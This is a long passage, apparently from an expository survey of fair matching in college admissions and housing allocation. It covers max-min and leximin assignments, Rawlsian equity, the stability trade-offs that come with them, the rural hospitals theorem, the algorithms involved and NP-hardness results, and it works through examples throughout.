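|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | a | b | c |
| Family 2 | b | a | c |
| Family 3 | a | c | b |

Families 1 and 2 both rank c last, so the rule has to give c to family 3, which ranks it second. Family 3 has no chance of getting a, even though it likes a as much as family 1 does, so it might pretend that c is its last choice. Demeulemeester and Pereyra's rule would then give it a with probability 1/2, c with probability 1/3 and b with probability 1/6. Lying is worth the risk if family 3 likes a much better than c.

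Afacan and Dur prove that no rule of their kind is strategyproof. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that rules that minimise the worst rank also fail a much weaker test. Under that test, a person who swaps two neighbouring options in her ranking must not change her chances of getting anything she ranks above them. Their own rule does resist one kind of manipulation, in that a group of people who rearrange only their top choices cannot change anybody's chances of getting the lower-ranked options.

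### Evidence from housing cooperatives

Demeulemeester and Pereyra tested their rule on the preferences of 408 families in 24 Uruguayan housing cooperatives. The families in each cooperative help construct a building and then have to divide the apartments without using prices. They particularly want to avoid an outcome where some families get their favourite apartment while others get one near the bottom of their list.

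The Rawlsian rule was compared with the probabilistic serial rule, a standard lottery method. Under the serial rule, all the families collect probability from their favourite apartment at the same speed. When an apartment runs out, the families collecting from it move on to their next choice, until everyone has a total probability of 1. The serial rule gave at least one family some chance of its last choice in 22 of the cooperatives, while the Rawlsian rule did so in only three, all small. In a cooperative of 39 families, the Rawlsian rule gave everyone their 14th choice or better, but the serial rule was expected to leave about eight families with something worse.

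In all 22 cooperatives where the two rules gave different results, more families were clearly better off under the Rawlsian rule than under the standard one. On average, 35 percent were clearly better off under the Rawlsian rule and 9 percent under the standard one. The rest either had the same result under both rules, or which rule was better for them depended on how strongly they felt about each apartment.

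However, the Rawlsian rule gave fewer families their first choice. It also led some families to envy others' lotteries, which does not happen under the standard rule. On average, 36 percent of a cooperative's families would certainly have preferred another family's lottery, and another 22 percent might have.

The families' preferences were not very similar, which probably made the Rawlsian rule look better than it would in college admissions. Demeulemeester and Pereyra also ran simulations with different levels of similarity. When preferences were completely random, the worst-off person received something 29 percent of the way down their list on average under the Rawlsian rule, compared with 96 percent under the standard rule. When nearly everyone had the same preferences, the figures were 97 and 100 percent. If students all want the same few colleges, some of them have to attend unpopular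 ones, and a rule based on ranks can do little to prevent that.

### Rawlsian equity

The rules so far compare whole assignments, so a student can't easily check whether hers is fair. *Rawlsian equity* (Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez, 2026) proposes a test that compares two people at a time. Suppose Ann ranks a room fourth and Ben ranks it second. Ann has the stronger claim because she would be accepting a lower choice than Ben would. If Ben has the room and Ann has something she likes less, she has Rawlsian envy. When two people rank a room equally, a fixed tie-breaking order decides whose claim is stronger. An assignment is Rawlsian equitable if nobody has Rawlsian envy.

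A Rawlsian equitable assignment always exists if there are enough places for everyone. For each room, the planner gives higher priority to people who rank it lower, and then runs deferred acceptance. Rawlsian envy is the same as a blocking pair under these priorities, so the stable assignments are exactly the Rawlsian equitable ones. Deferred acceptance finds the stable assignment that every person likes best.

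The result can be inefficient. Suppose Ann and Ben both rank three rooms in the order a, b, c, while Cara ranks them b, a, c, and ties go to Ann first, then Ben, then Cara. Deferred acceptance gives b to Ann, c to Ben and a to Cara. Ann and Cara would both prefer to trade, which would leave Ben with c as before. But Ben would then have Rawlsian envy of Cara, because he ranks b second and she ranks it first. Since the best equitable assignment is inefficient, no assignment here is both equitable and Pareto efficient.

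People can also gain by lying, since their rankings determine their priorities. If all three rank the rooms in the order a, b, c, then Ann gets a, Ben gets b and Cara gets c. Ben can get a by pretending to prefer b, because a then looks like his second choice, which gives him a stronger claim to it than Ann. Ekici and colleagues prove that no rule that always produces an equitable assignment is strategyproof.

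Ekici and colleagues say they use Rawls's name only in a narrow sense, and concede that leximin probably reflects his principle more directly. Their test can favour the better-off person, which makes it odd to call it Rawlsian. Suppose Ann has her fifth choice and wants Ben's room, which she ranks first and he ranks second. She is much worse off than Ben, but has no claim to the room because she ranks it higher than he does. In the running example, all the students rank A first, so the tie-breaking order determines the whole assignment. The result is the stable assignment if ties favour the stronger students, and the max-min assignment if they favour the weaker ones.

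### How badly can stability treat one student?

Ortega and colleagues measure how much worse stable procedures can be for the worst-off student than the best possible assignment. They take the rank of the school that the worst-off student gets and divide it by the smallest number that the worst-off student's rank could be under any assignment. With $n$ schools, this ratio can be as high as $n/2$ under deferred acceptance.

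Their example has six students and six schools with one place each. Student 1 ranks school 1 first and school 6 second. Every other student's first choice is the school whose number is one less than hers. Student 2 ranks school 2 second, student 3 ranks school 3 third, and so on to student 6, who ranks school 6 last. Every school most prefers the student with its own number, apart from some preferences that don't affect the result. In the only stable assignment, each student attends the school with her own number, so student 6 gets her sixth choice. If student 1 moved to school 6, all the others could have their first choice, and student 1 would have her second. The worst rank would be 2 instead of 6, so the ratio is $6/2 = 3$.

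The ratio can't exceed $n/2$. No student can do worse than her $n$-th choice, and if everyone could have their first choice, deferred acceptance would give it to them. In every other case, the lowest achievable worst rank is at least 2.

Economists have designed several procedures that start from deferred acceptance and then make some students better off without making any worse off. These can't help student 6, because the stable assignment is already Pareto efficient, so any improvement for her would hurt another student. Ortega and colleagues prove that the same bound of $n/2$ holds for all such procedures. We can infer little about a typical year from this worst case, but it means that a planner who refuses to make any student worse off than under deferred acceptance may have to accept a very bad result for someone.

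### Students and colleges in one list

When Narang and colleagues apply leximin to a single list of students and colleges, they consider only stable assignments. They assume the two sides matter equally, and admit that this "is up for debate".

If the planner may also choose unstable assignments, adding the students' utilities to the list doesn't change the result in the running example. As long as all students value a first choice equally and a second choice equally, they add the same four numbers to the list in every full assignment. The result then depends only on the colleges' utilities, and leximin still assigns students 3 and 4 to A.

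The students do make a difference if students 1 and 2 prefer A and students 3 and 4 prefer B. If a first choice is worth 2 to a student and a second choice 1, the stable assignment has the list (2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 19) and the max-min assignment has (1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 7), so leximin prefers the stable one. If a first choice is worth 10 and a second choice 8, the lists become (3, 10, 10, 10, 10, 19) and (7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8), and leximin prefers the max-min assignment. The planner therefore has to decide whether a college with a weak class is worse off than a student at her second choice. This is even harder than comparing two colleges, because colleges and students value different kinds of things.

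Narang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty in one version of their model, where a student and a college value each other equally, on the idea that both benefit from the job the student eventually gets. But a college's utility is the sum of its students' values, so a college with any students is at least as well off as each of them. Unless some college is empty, the lowest number in the list belongs to a student. A planner who adopted this list to help weak colleges would therefore give first priority to the worst-off student.

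## Can the worst-off college be helped without making the assignment unstable?

The max-min assignment in the running example has two blocking pairs, A with student 1 and A with student 2. If A admits student 1 in place of student 4, student 4 can take student 1's place at B. A can then admit student 2 in place of student 3, who also goes to B. This restores the stable assignment, in which B's utility is 3.

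So B keeps its 7 only if the planner can stop A from making these deals. A government that registers every student in the country probably can. The history of American medical internships suggests that this is harder where participation is voluntary. In the late 1940s, medical schools and hospital associations tried to regulate when hospitals could make offers and how long students could consider them. A hospital representative reported that as many as 25 percent of hospitals broke the rules (Roth 1984, *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*). The clearinghouse that took over in 1951 produced stable assignments, and over 95 percent of eligible students and hospitals joined it voluntarily in its first years.

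### The rural hospitals theorem

A planner who wants to keep stability can look for the stable assignment that is best for the worst-off college. The running example has only one stable assignment, so there is nothing to choose. Other markets have many, but the *rural hospitals theorem* limits what the choice can achieve. The theorem assumes that students and colleges rank each other individually and without ties. For any two stable assignments, it states that

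- the same students have places in both,
- each college has the same number of students in both, and
- a college with an empty place in one has exactly the same students in both.

The rural hospitals theorem gets its name from the American internship market. Around 1950, hospitals offered about 9,300 internships to about 6,000 graduates, so many places were bound to stay empty, often in rural hospitals. People wondered whether a different matching procedure would help. Roth (1984) proved that each hospital fills the same number of places in every stable matching, and Roth (1986), in *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals*, proved that a hospital with empty places also gets the same doctors in every stable matching.

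To prove this, let $D$ be the assignment that deferred acceptance produces when students apply, and let $M$ be any other stable assignment. Every student likes $D$ at least as much as $M$, so everyone with a place in $M$ also has one in $D$. Now take a college with an empty place in $M$. If a student attended it in $D$ but not in $M$, she would prefer it to her assignment in $M$, and the two would block $M$. So the college's students in $D$ all attend it in $M$ too. A college that is full in $M$ can't have more students in $D$ either, so no college has more students in $D$ than in $M$. But $D$ places at least as many students overall, so each college must have the same number of students in both. A college with an empty place therefore has exactly the same students in both.

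An unpopular college with empty places therefore has the same utility in every stable assignment, even if its utility depends on its group of students as a whole. If it is the worst-off college, choosing a different stable assignment cannot raise the minimum utility.

A college that fills its places can have different students in different stable assignments. If all the colleges' utilities are additive, the planner doesn't need to search through these assignments, because deferred acceptance with colleges making the offers gives every college the best group it can have in any of them. It therefore maximises the lowest college utility, the sum and the product among stable assignments. However, each student does no better than in any other stable assignment.

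Choosing a different stable assignment may also change very little. When Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the American doctors' match in the 1990s, they found that only about one applicant in a thousand would get a different job if applicants, rather than hospitals, made the offers.

### Choosing the stable assignment with the best mix

The choice is less obvious if colleges rank students individually but the planner judges each college by its mix of students. Csáji and Sun show how to find the best stable assignment in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the market's size. The planner can use almost any measure of a college's result, as long as a computer can evaluate it quickly.

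Suppose two colleges, North and South, have two places each. Eva and Finn prefer North, while Gita and Hugo prefer South. North ranks the students Gita, Hugo, Eva, Finn, and South ranks them Eva, Finn, Gita, Hugo. There are three stable assignments.

| Stable assignment | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Best for students | Eva, Finn | Gita, Hugo |
| In between | Eva, Hugo | Finn, Gita |
| Best for colleges | Gita, Hugo | Eva, Finn |

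The planner might want each college to have students from both the city and the countryside. If Eva and Finn come from the city and Gita and Hugo come from the countryside, only the assignment in between achieves this, and neither version of deferred acceptance produces it.

The number of stable assignments can grow exponentially with the size of the market, so the planner can't list them all in a large market. But each college has only a few possible groups of students across these assignments. Under the *comparability theorem*, a college that gets different groups in two stable assignments is full in both, and one of the groups consists of its favourite students from the two groups combined. For example, North could get Eva and Finn or Eva and Hugo, and its favourite two of the three are Hugo and Eva. Two different groups therefore never have the same lowest-ranked student, so a college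 can't have more possible groups than acceptable students.

To find North's groups, the planner runs deferred acceptance with students applying, which gives North Eva and Finn. The planner then bars Finn, the lower-ranked of the two, from North and lets the procedure continue. Finn applies to South, which drops Hugo, and Hugo applies to North. North now has Eva and Hugo. Barring Eva in the same way gives North Gita and Hugo. Barring Hugo would leave him with no college to apply to. He has a place in every stable assignment, so there are no more groups to find.

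Next, Csáji and Sun replace the planner's measure with a separate weight for each student at each college. Let $g_c(E)$ be the cost of giving college $c$ the group $E$, with lower costs for better mixes. List the college's possible groups $E_1, E_2, \dots$ from its favourite to its least favourite, and let $s_j$ be the lowest-ranked student in $E_j$. The weights are

$$w_c(s_j) = g_c(E_j) - \sum_{s \in E_j,\ s \ne s_j} w_c(s),$$

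and any student who is never the lowest-ranked has a weight of 0. Every other student in $E_j$ already has a weight by the time the formula needs it, because she ranks above $s_j$ and so can only be the lowest in a group the college likes better.

Suppose a mixed group has a penalty of 0 and an unmixed one a penalty of 1. At North, Gita has a weight of 0, Hugo 1, Eva −1 and Finn 2. The weights of Gita and Hugo add up to 1, those of Eva and Hugo to 0, and those of Eva and Finn to 1, all matching the penalties for those groups. Gita's and Eva's weights add up to −1, which is wrong for a mixed group, but this error is harmless because no stable assignment puts both of them at North. The planner can now use older algorithms that find the stable assignment with the smallest total weight.

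For the max-min version, the planner repeats this with different threshold levels, each time setting the cost at 0 for every group that reaches the level and at 1 for every other group. A stable assignment with a total cost of 0 brings every college up to the level. The planner looks for the highest level at which such an assignment exists, and has to try at most as many levels as there are acceptable pairs of a student and a college. If several stable assignments are equally good by this measure, one of them is at least as good for every student as any of the others.

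Csáji and Sun also give a faster procedure for diversity targets, such as a minimum number of rural students at each college. The rural hospitals theorem lets them turn minimums into maximums. If a college has 30 students in every stable assignment and needs at least 10 from rural areas, it can have at most 20 from elsewhere. The procedure runs deferred acceptance, and whenever a college exceeds a maximum, it bars the lowest-ranked student who counts towards that maximum, along with everyone the college ranks below her. If no stable assignment meets all the limits, the planner loosens them all by one student at a time, which keeps the largest violation as small as possible. Without the stability requirement, deciding whether an assignment can meet all the targets is NP-hard, and stability makes the problem easier because it leaves few groups to consider.

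They tested their methods on randomly generated markets, 50 for each setting, against two procedures that reserve places for particular categories of student. The reserve procedures can come closer to the diversity targets, but they produce blocking pairs. The theory guarantees that the stable methods never do.

This kind of stability depends only on the colleges' rankings of individuals. In the assignment that is best for colleges by those rankings, North has two rural students. If North wanted a mix, it would replace one of them with Eva, who would gladly move. The method therefore suits a country where the law requires colleges to follow an exam ranking and only the planner cares about the mix. It doesn't ensure stability when colleges have their own utilities over sets of students.

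### Leaving places empty

The planner can raise the lowest utility further by allowing empty places at popular colleges and ruling out only justified envy. In the running example, the planner could send student 1 to A and students 2 and 3 to B, leaving student 4 without a place. The colleges' utilities are then 10 and 5, so the lowest is 5, compared with 3 in the stable assignment and 7 in the max-min assignment. Nobody has justified envy, because student 1 is A's favorite and B prefers both of its students to student 4.

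Helping B means that student 2 loses her first choice, student 4 loses her place, and A has an empty place that three students want. Deferred acceptance would produce the same assignment if the planner cut A's quota to one. If B had a third place, it could also take student 4 and reach a utility of 6. Closing places at a popular college is therefore less wasteful when the unpopular colleges have room to spare, which is exactly when the rural hospitals theorem prevents stable assignments from helping them.

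Japan follows this approach when it cuts the number of places for new doctors in popular cities. The government caps the number of medical residents in each prefecture, and if the hospitals there offer more places than the cap, it cuts their quotas in proportion. The economists Yuichiro Kamada and Fuhito Kojima showed that fixed cuts at each hospital are stricter than the cap requires. Suppose a prefecture has a cap of ten and two hospitals with ten places each, which the government cuts to five each. If eight residents want the first hospital and two want the second, the first has to turn three away, even though admitting them would keep the prefecture within its cap. Kamada and Kojima proposed a version of deferred acceptance in which a hospital may exceed its reduced quota as long as its prefecture stays within the cap. Under their version, every resident does at least as well as under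 the government's procedure.

A regional cap is still an imprecise way to help the worst-off institution. It limits how many doctors or students popular regions can take, but those displaced then apply wherever else they prefer, which may not be where the need is greatest.

### Leximin when everyone agrees on the rankings

Narang and colleagues also let places stay empty, and they look for a leximin assignment among those that place every student and give nobody justified envy. They start with the case where all students agree on the ranking of colleges and all colleges agree on the ranking of students. The top college must then take some number of the highest-ranked students, the second college the next highest, and so on. Otherwise, some student would be at a lower-ranked college than someone ranked below her, and she would have justified envy.

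The planner therefore only has to decide how many students each college gets. This still leaves too many possibilities to try one by one, since there are about 1.7 trillion ways to divide a ranked list of 100 students among ten colleges so that each gets at least one.

The algorithm FaSt handles the special case where a student and a college value each other equally. It first gives one student to every college except the top one, which gets the rest. It then adds students to the lowest college one at a time. With each addition, every college in between passes its lowest-ranked student down and receives one from above, so only the top college shrinks. When adding another student to the lowest college would no longer improve the leximin list, the algorithm moves on to the next college up. With $m$ colleges and $n$ students, the number of steps is at most proportional to $mn$, written $O(mn)$.

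Suppose A and B have three places each, and each student in the running example values each college as much as that college values the student. FaSt compares three assignments.

| Students at A | Students at B | Utilities of A and B | Sorted list of all six utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 23, 1 | 1, 1, 4, 9, 10, 23 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 19, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 19 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 10, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 10 |

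It chooses the middle row, because 9 is greater than 6 in the fourth position. If only the colleges counted, the last row would be best, with a lowest utility of 6. Sending student 2 to B would double B's utility but cut the student's from 9 to 3.

A second algorithm, FaSt-Gen, doesn't assume equal values and takes $O(m^2n^2)$ time. It repeatedly tries to add a student to the worst-off college among those whose size isn't settled. If this makes the leximin list worse, it identifies the student or college that caused the decline. It then fixes the size limits accordingly, unless further moves might make up for the decline.

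The problem becomes much harder without these common rankings, or with ties.

| Preferences | No ties | Ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Common rankings, equal values | $O(mn)$ | NP-hard, even with two colleges |
| Common rankings | $O(m^2n^2)$ | APX-hard |
| Any rankings, two colleges | $O(n^2)$ | NP-hard |
| Any rankings | NP-hard | APX-hard |

APX-hard means that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best result in every case. Indian engineering admissions nearly have common rankings, but Narang and colleagues acknowledge that a few students strongly prefer particular locations. When there are more than two colleges, their fast algorithms don't cover even those few exceptions.

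The proof of NP-hardness without ties uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a target $T$. Each number $a_i$ becomes a student worth $a_i$ to one special college. The student's first choice is an ordinary college that already has a student it prefers, so she can go to the special college without having justified envy. The students' utilities are set so that leximin brings the special college's total as close to $T$ as possible without exceeding it. A fast method for finding the leximin assignment would therefore solve subset sum quickly, which no known method does in general.

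This doesn't contradict Csáji and Sun's efficient method, because the two papers solve different problems. The ordinary colleges in the proof have free places. Under the usual definition of stability, a student at the special college would form a blocking pair with her first choice, so the only stable assignment gives every student her first choice and leaves the special college empty. Narang and colleagues allow colleges to leave places empty even when students want them, so each of these students could go to either college, and the number of combinations doubles with every student. They also count the students' utilities, which the proof needs to cap the special college at $T$. The treatment of empty places probably matters more, since Csáji and Sun's method also works when the planner adds up students' and colleges' costs.

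### Measuring how much stability is lost

Another approach is to impose fairness first and see how much stability is left. *Fairness-Stability Trade-offs in Many-to-One Matching* (Qin, 2026) does this for firms and workers. The workers care only about their wages, so the planner can use payments to discourage deals that would upset the assignment. An assignment has a *core factor* of $\alpha$ if the planner can set payments so that every group of firms and workers gets at least a share $\alpha$ of what it could produce on its own. A factor of 1 means that no group can gain by breaking away. For any assignment, the planner can find the highest possible factor with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

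If A and B were firms with two places each, the max-min assignment would have a core factor of 7/11, or about 0.64. The factor can't be higher because this assignment produces 14 points in total, while the firms and workers together could produce 22.

Qin's fairness standard, *envy-freeness up to one item* (EF1), is much weaker than max-min. Under EF1, a firm may prefer another firm's workers to its own only if removing one of those workers would end that preference. The stable assignment in the running example already meets EF1, because B's students are worth 3 to it, and A's group without student 1 would also be worth 3 to B. EF1 therefore wouldn't require the planner to help B.

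Even this standard can require giving up a lot of stability. For each worker, take the ratio of the lowest positive value any firm puts on them to the highest, and let $\delta$ be the smallest of these ratios. With two firms and no quotas, there is always an EF1 assignment with a core factor of at least $(1+\delta)/2$, and in the worst case no EF1 assignment has a higher one. With $m$ firms and no lower limit on $\delta$, the worst case is $1/m$, so with ten firms the most stable EF1 assignment might have a core factor of only 0.1.

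These results apply to college admissions only as far as money can make up for attending a less popular college. B might attract student 1 with a scholarship, but she cares about more than the money.

### When no stable assignment exists

All the stability results so far concern colleges that rank students individually or add up their separate values. When colleges rank whole groups of students instead, a stable assignment may not exist. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues give an example with five students and two colleges, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that have two places each. Each college ranks the groups it would accept and prefers having no students to any other group.

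| | Preferences, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| $c_1$ | {2, 5}, {4, 5}, {1, 4}, {1, 2}, {2} |
| $c_2$ | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 5}, {3, 4}, {1, 3}, {1}, {3} |
| Students 1 and 2 | $c_1$, $c_2$ |
| Students 3, 4 and 5 | $c_2$, $c_1$ |

If students 4 and 5 start at $c_1$ and students 1 and 2 start at $c_2$, satisfying one blocking pair after another can lead back to the same assignment after nine steps. This cycle doesn't by itself prove that no stable assignment exists, because satisfying the pairs in a different order might lead to one. Donald Knuth showed in 1976 that such cycles can occur even in one-to-one markets, which always have a stable assignment.

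We can complete the proof by going through everything that $c_1$ could have.

- *Students 2 and 5.* If $c_2$ has students 3 and 4, it would rather have 5 than 4, and student 5 would rather be there. If $c_2$ has 1 and 3, it would rather have 4 than 1, and student 4 has no place. If $c_2$ has only student 1, only student 3 or nobody, it has room for one of those two who has no place, and it wants her.
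- *Students 4 and 5.* Student 2 likes $c_1$ best, and $c_1$ would take her in place of student 4.
- *Students 1 and 4.* If student 5 has no place, $c_1$ would take her in place of student 1. If she has one, she must be at $c_2$ with student 3. Student 2 then has no place, and $c_2$ would take her in place of student 5.
- *Students 1 and 2.* No group on $c_2$'s list contains both 4 and 5, so at least one of them has no place. $c_1$ would take student 4 in place of 2, or student 5 in place of 1.
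- *Student 2 alone.* Student 1 likes $c_1$ best, and $c_1$ has room for her and would rather have both.
- *Nobody.* Student 2 likes $c_1$ best, and $c_1$ would take her.

Every assignment therefore has a blocking pair. A max-min assignment, however, always exists. If a college's utility is one divided by the rank of its group, the max-min value is 1/2. A higher value would require both colleges to get their first choice, but both first choices include student 2. The planner can reach 1/2 by sending students 4 and 5 to $c_1$, and either students 1 and 2 or students 2 and 3 to $c_2$. Leximin picks students 1 and 2 for $c_2$, because they are its first choice.

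Student 2 and $c_1$ block both of these assignments, so the planner still has to stop them from making their own arrangement. But every other assignment has a blocking pair too, so this is no reason in principle to prefer one of them. The case for max-min is therefore stronger here than in the running example, where the planner gives up a stable assignment to help B.

### Substitutability

Yiepnou Nana and colleagues introduce the problem as one of non-linear utility, and mention additivity and responsiveness as assumptions that guarantee stability. The classical condition is weaker than either. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced it in 1982 for firms that hire workers, and economists call it *substitutability*. Let $\mathrm{Ch}_c(S)$ be the group that college $c$ would choose from a set of applicants $S$. The college's preferences are substitutable if, for any two applicants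 $s$ and $t$ in $S$,

$$s \in \mathrm{Ch}_c(S) \quad \text{implies} \quad s \in \mathrm{Ch}_c(S \setminus \{t\}).$$

A college that would choose a student still chooses her when another applicant withdraws. So if it rejects a student during deferred acceptance, it would also reject her after more students had applied. The procedure therefore still ends in a stable assignment.

In the example with five students, $c_1$ violates this condition. It would choose both students 2 and 5 if they were the only applicants, but it would reject student 5 if student 2 withdrew.

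A college can value diversity without violating substitutability. For example, a college might value a first physicist at 10, a second at 4 and a historian at 8. Its utility isn't additive, but if one applicant withdraws, it never has a reason to drop any of the others it had chosen. If every college's preferences were substitutable, a stable assignment would exist.

Submodularity, however, isn't enough. Suppose a music college with two places and four applicants wants its students to play as many different instruments between them as possible. This utility is submodular, since a new student can't add more instruments to a larger group than to a smaller one within it.

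| Applicant | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Iris | violin, viola, cello |
| Jonas | flute, oboe, horn |
| Karin | violin, viola, flute |
| Leo | cello, oboe |

The college chooses Iris and Jonas, who play six instruments between them. If Jonas withdraws, Iris and either Karin or Leo would play only four, while Karin and Leo together play five, so the college drops Iris and takes them. Its preferences therefore aren't substitutable, and planners can't count on stability just because each extra student of the same kind is worth less than the last.

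It is harder to say how often the lack of a stable assignment would be a problem in practice. Married doctors who want jobs near each other cause a similar difficulty on the other side of the market, and Roth showed that a stable assignment may then not exist. But Csáji and Sun cite a 2013 result by Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth that in large random markets, the probability that a stable assignment exists approaches one if the number of couples grows slowly enough, for instance in proportion to the square root of the size of the market. Something similar might hold if only a few colleges cared about particular combinations of students. In Yiepnou Nana and colleagues' model, every college does, so the result for couples gives little reassurance there. Their example proves that stability can fail, but they don't measure how often it does.

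## How hard is it to find the best assignment?

The running example has only six full assignments, so the planner can check them all. With ten colleges and 500 students, each student can go to any college or to none, which gives $11^{500}$ combinations, a 521-digit number, before quotas rule any out. Csáji and Sun's search over stable assignments is fast because stability leaves each college only a few possible groups of students. A planner who gives up stability loses this advantage, and the difficulty then depends mainly on what the colleges value.

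### Cases with fast exact methods

If every college has one place, the planner can find the max-min value by testing levels $T$. With $n$ colleges and $m$ students, there are at most $nm$ levels to consider, because a college's utility is either zero or its value for some student. Testing the middle remaining level rules out about half of the others, so a million levels take about 20 tests.

Suppose A and B have one place each and all four students of the running example apply. The positive levels are 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10. Level 3 passes, and level 9 fails because B values nobody that highly, so only level 4 is left to check. At this level A accepts student 1, 2 or 3, and B accepts only student 1. If the planner has already given student 1 to A, A can take student 2 instead and release student 1 to B. Level 4 therefore passes and is the max-min value. In a larger market, such a chain of moves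 may run through many colleges, but a computer can find it quickly. If some college has no student and no chain of moves can provide one, the level fails.

Galichon and colleagues use the same halving search to help the worst-off student, and it still works when colleges have larger quotas. Each student attends only one college, so the search can test separately whether each possible match reaches the level. But when a college has several places, its total is the sum of its students' values, and testing matches separately can't show which combinations of students reach the level.

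Even so, the test gives a rough answer for additive utilities. Let $T_1$ be the highest level that every college can reach with a single student, and let $q$ be the largest quota. The max-min value is at least $T_1$. It is at most $q\,T_1$, because a college that reaches some level with $q$ students or fewer must have one student worth at least $1/q$ of that level. In the running example, $T_1$ is 4 and the quotas are 2, so the max-min value lies between 4 and 8. The true value is 7. In *On Allocations that Maximize Fairness*, Feige bounds the max-min value similarly before applying a more powerful method.

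The planner can also find an exact answer if each college values an assignment by the number of acceptable students it admits. The problem can be pictured as a network of pipes. One unit of water can flow into each student, and from there to any college that finds her acceptable. Each college has an outlet that carries at most $T$ units, where $T$ is no larger than the smallest quota. If there are $n$ colleges, each can have $T$ acceptable students exactly when $nT$ units can flow through the network. Standard algorithms find the largest flow quickly, and because all the capacities are whole numbers, they can find one that doesn't split any student between colleges.

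A failed test shows which colleges are short of students. Suppose one college accepts only students 1 and 2, and another accepts only students 1, 2 and 3. These colleges can't both reach a level of 2, because that would take four students and they accept only three between them.

The network can also include some diversity targets. If a college has a target number of students for each band of English scores, the planner gives it a separate pipe for each band. Students beyond a band's target add nothing to the college's count. *Achieving Balanced Representation in School Choice with Diversity Goals* (2024) uses a network to solve a related problem within a school. Among the selections that best meet the school's diversity goals, it looks for one that maximizes the lowest selection ratio of any student type. Its network has a node for each type and combination of types instead of each student,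 so the flow problem doesn't get harder as the number of applicants grows.

### An integer program

With additive utilities and larger quotas, the planner can still write the problem in a form that standard software accepts. The planner keeps the 0-or-1 variables $x_{c,s}$ and the constraints on places and quotas from the original max-min problem, and replaces the minimum with a new variable $t$:

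$$\max\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s v_c(s)\,x_{c,s} \ge t \ \text{ for every college } c.$$

The software usually begins by letting the planner split students, so that $x_{c,s}$ can be any number from 0 to 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Its optimal value is an upper limit on the value of any assignment that doesn't split students. The software then picks a split student and a college, considers the case where the college admits her and the case where it doesn't, and repeats the process within each case. It drops any case whose upper limit is no higher than the value of an assignment it has already found.

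In the running example, the first upper limit is 7, B's best possible utility, so the software can stop as soon as it finds the assignment with utilities of 7 and 7. In other markets it may have to consider an enormous number of cases.

Set utilities need a different program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each group that each college could admit. This works for any utility, but there may be far too many groups. A college with 50 places and 500 applicants has about $10^{69}$ possible groups of 50.

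### Two colleges are enough to make it hard

Finding the best assignment is NP-hard even if there are only two colleges and they agree on each student's value. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. Each number becomes a student who is worth that number to both colleges, and each college has enough places for everyone. If the numbers add up to $2H$, the max-min value is $H$ when an equal split exists and less than $H$ when it doesn't. A fast exact method for the max-min problem would therefore solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

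For example, students worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 have a total of 30, and the planner can give each college 15 by sending the students worth 8 and 7 to one college and the rest to the other. Students worth 9, 7, 5 and 5 have a total of 26, but no group of them is worth 13. The best split gives the colleges 14 and 12.

A planner with two colleges and ordinary exam scores can find the best assignment despite this kind of hardness. The planner can consider the students one at a time and record which results are possible so far: each college's headcount, A's total score, and the highest total that B could have alongside them. If each college has 50 places and scores are whole numbers up to 100, there are about 13 million combinations to record. The method is slow only when the scores are very large numbers, and rounding them then loses little accuracy. Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna (2009), in *On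 Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness*, credit Gerhard Woeginger with a method that gets as close to the best result as desired for any fixed number of agents with additive utilities.

The number of combinations multiplies with each added college, so this approach becomes impractical for a national system. If all the colleges value students alike and quotas don't bind, another of Woeginger's methods can still get as close to the best assignment as desired. The serious difficulty arises when there are many colleges and they value students differently.

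### The Santa Claus problem

Without quotas, this is the Santa Claus problem, which is well known in computer science. Santa Claus has gifts that he can't divide, each child values them differently, and he wants the least happy child to be as happy as possible. Here the colleges are the children and the students are the gifts. Some authors use the name only for the *restricted* case, in which a gift has the same value for every child who wants it and no value for the others.

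Since the exact answer is infeasible to compute in general, researchers look for algorithms with a guaranteed approximation factor. A factor of 2 means the worst-off child gets at least half the max-min value. Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani proved in 2005 that guaranteeing any factor below 2 is NP-hard. According to Feige, this holds even in the restricted case, and Chakrabarty and colleagues note that it holds even if at most two children want each gift.

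The following proof of the result for colleges uses a timetable puzzle. There are $k$ tutors, $k$ rooms and $k$ hours, and a list of allowed triples, each with one tutor, one room and one hour. The puzzle is to choose $k$ allowed triples that use every tutor, room and hour exactly once. This is the three-dimensional matching problem, which is NP-hard.

Each allowed triple becomes a college, and each room and each hour becomes an ordinary student, worth 1 to the colleges whose triples include it. For each tutor who appears in $r$ triples, there are also $r-1$ star students, each worth 2 to those $r$ colleges and nothing to the others. At least one of the tutor's colleges must go without a star, and it can reach a utility of 2 only by getting both the room and the hour in its triple. The $2k$ ordinary students are enough for only one such college per tutor. So every college can reach a utility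 of 2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

All the utilities are whole numbers, so if the puzzle has no solution, some college gets 1 or less. An algorithm with a factor below 2 would always return a lowest utility above 1 when 2 is possible, so it would solve the puzzle.

No college in this construction needs more than two students, so the result holds even if every quota is two. In that case, the one-student test guarantees a factor of 2, because the max-min value is at most $2T_1$. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor when every quota is two and utilities are additive, unless P equals NP.

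### Turning quotas into diminishing returns

Most research on the Santa Claus problem has no quotas, but we can build a quota into an additive utility. Suppose the planner may send a college any number of students, and the college counts only the best $q_c$ of them:

$$\tilde U_c(S) = \max\Big\{\sum_{s \in R} v_c(s) \;:\; R \subseteq S,\ |R| \le q_c\Big\}.$$

If the planner sends students 1, 2 and 3 to B in the running example, only students 1 and 2 count toward B's utility, which is 7. Student 3 adds nothing, although she would add 2 if B had only student 1.

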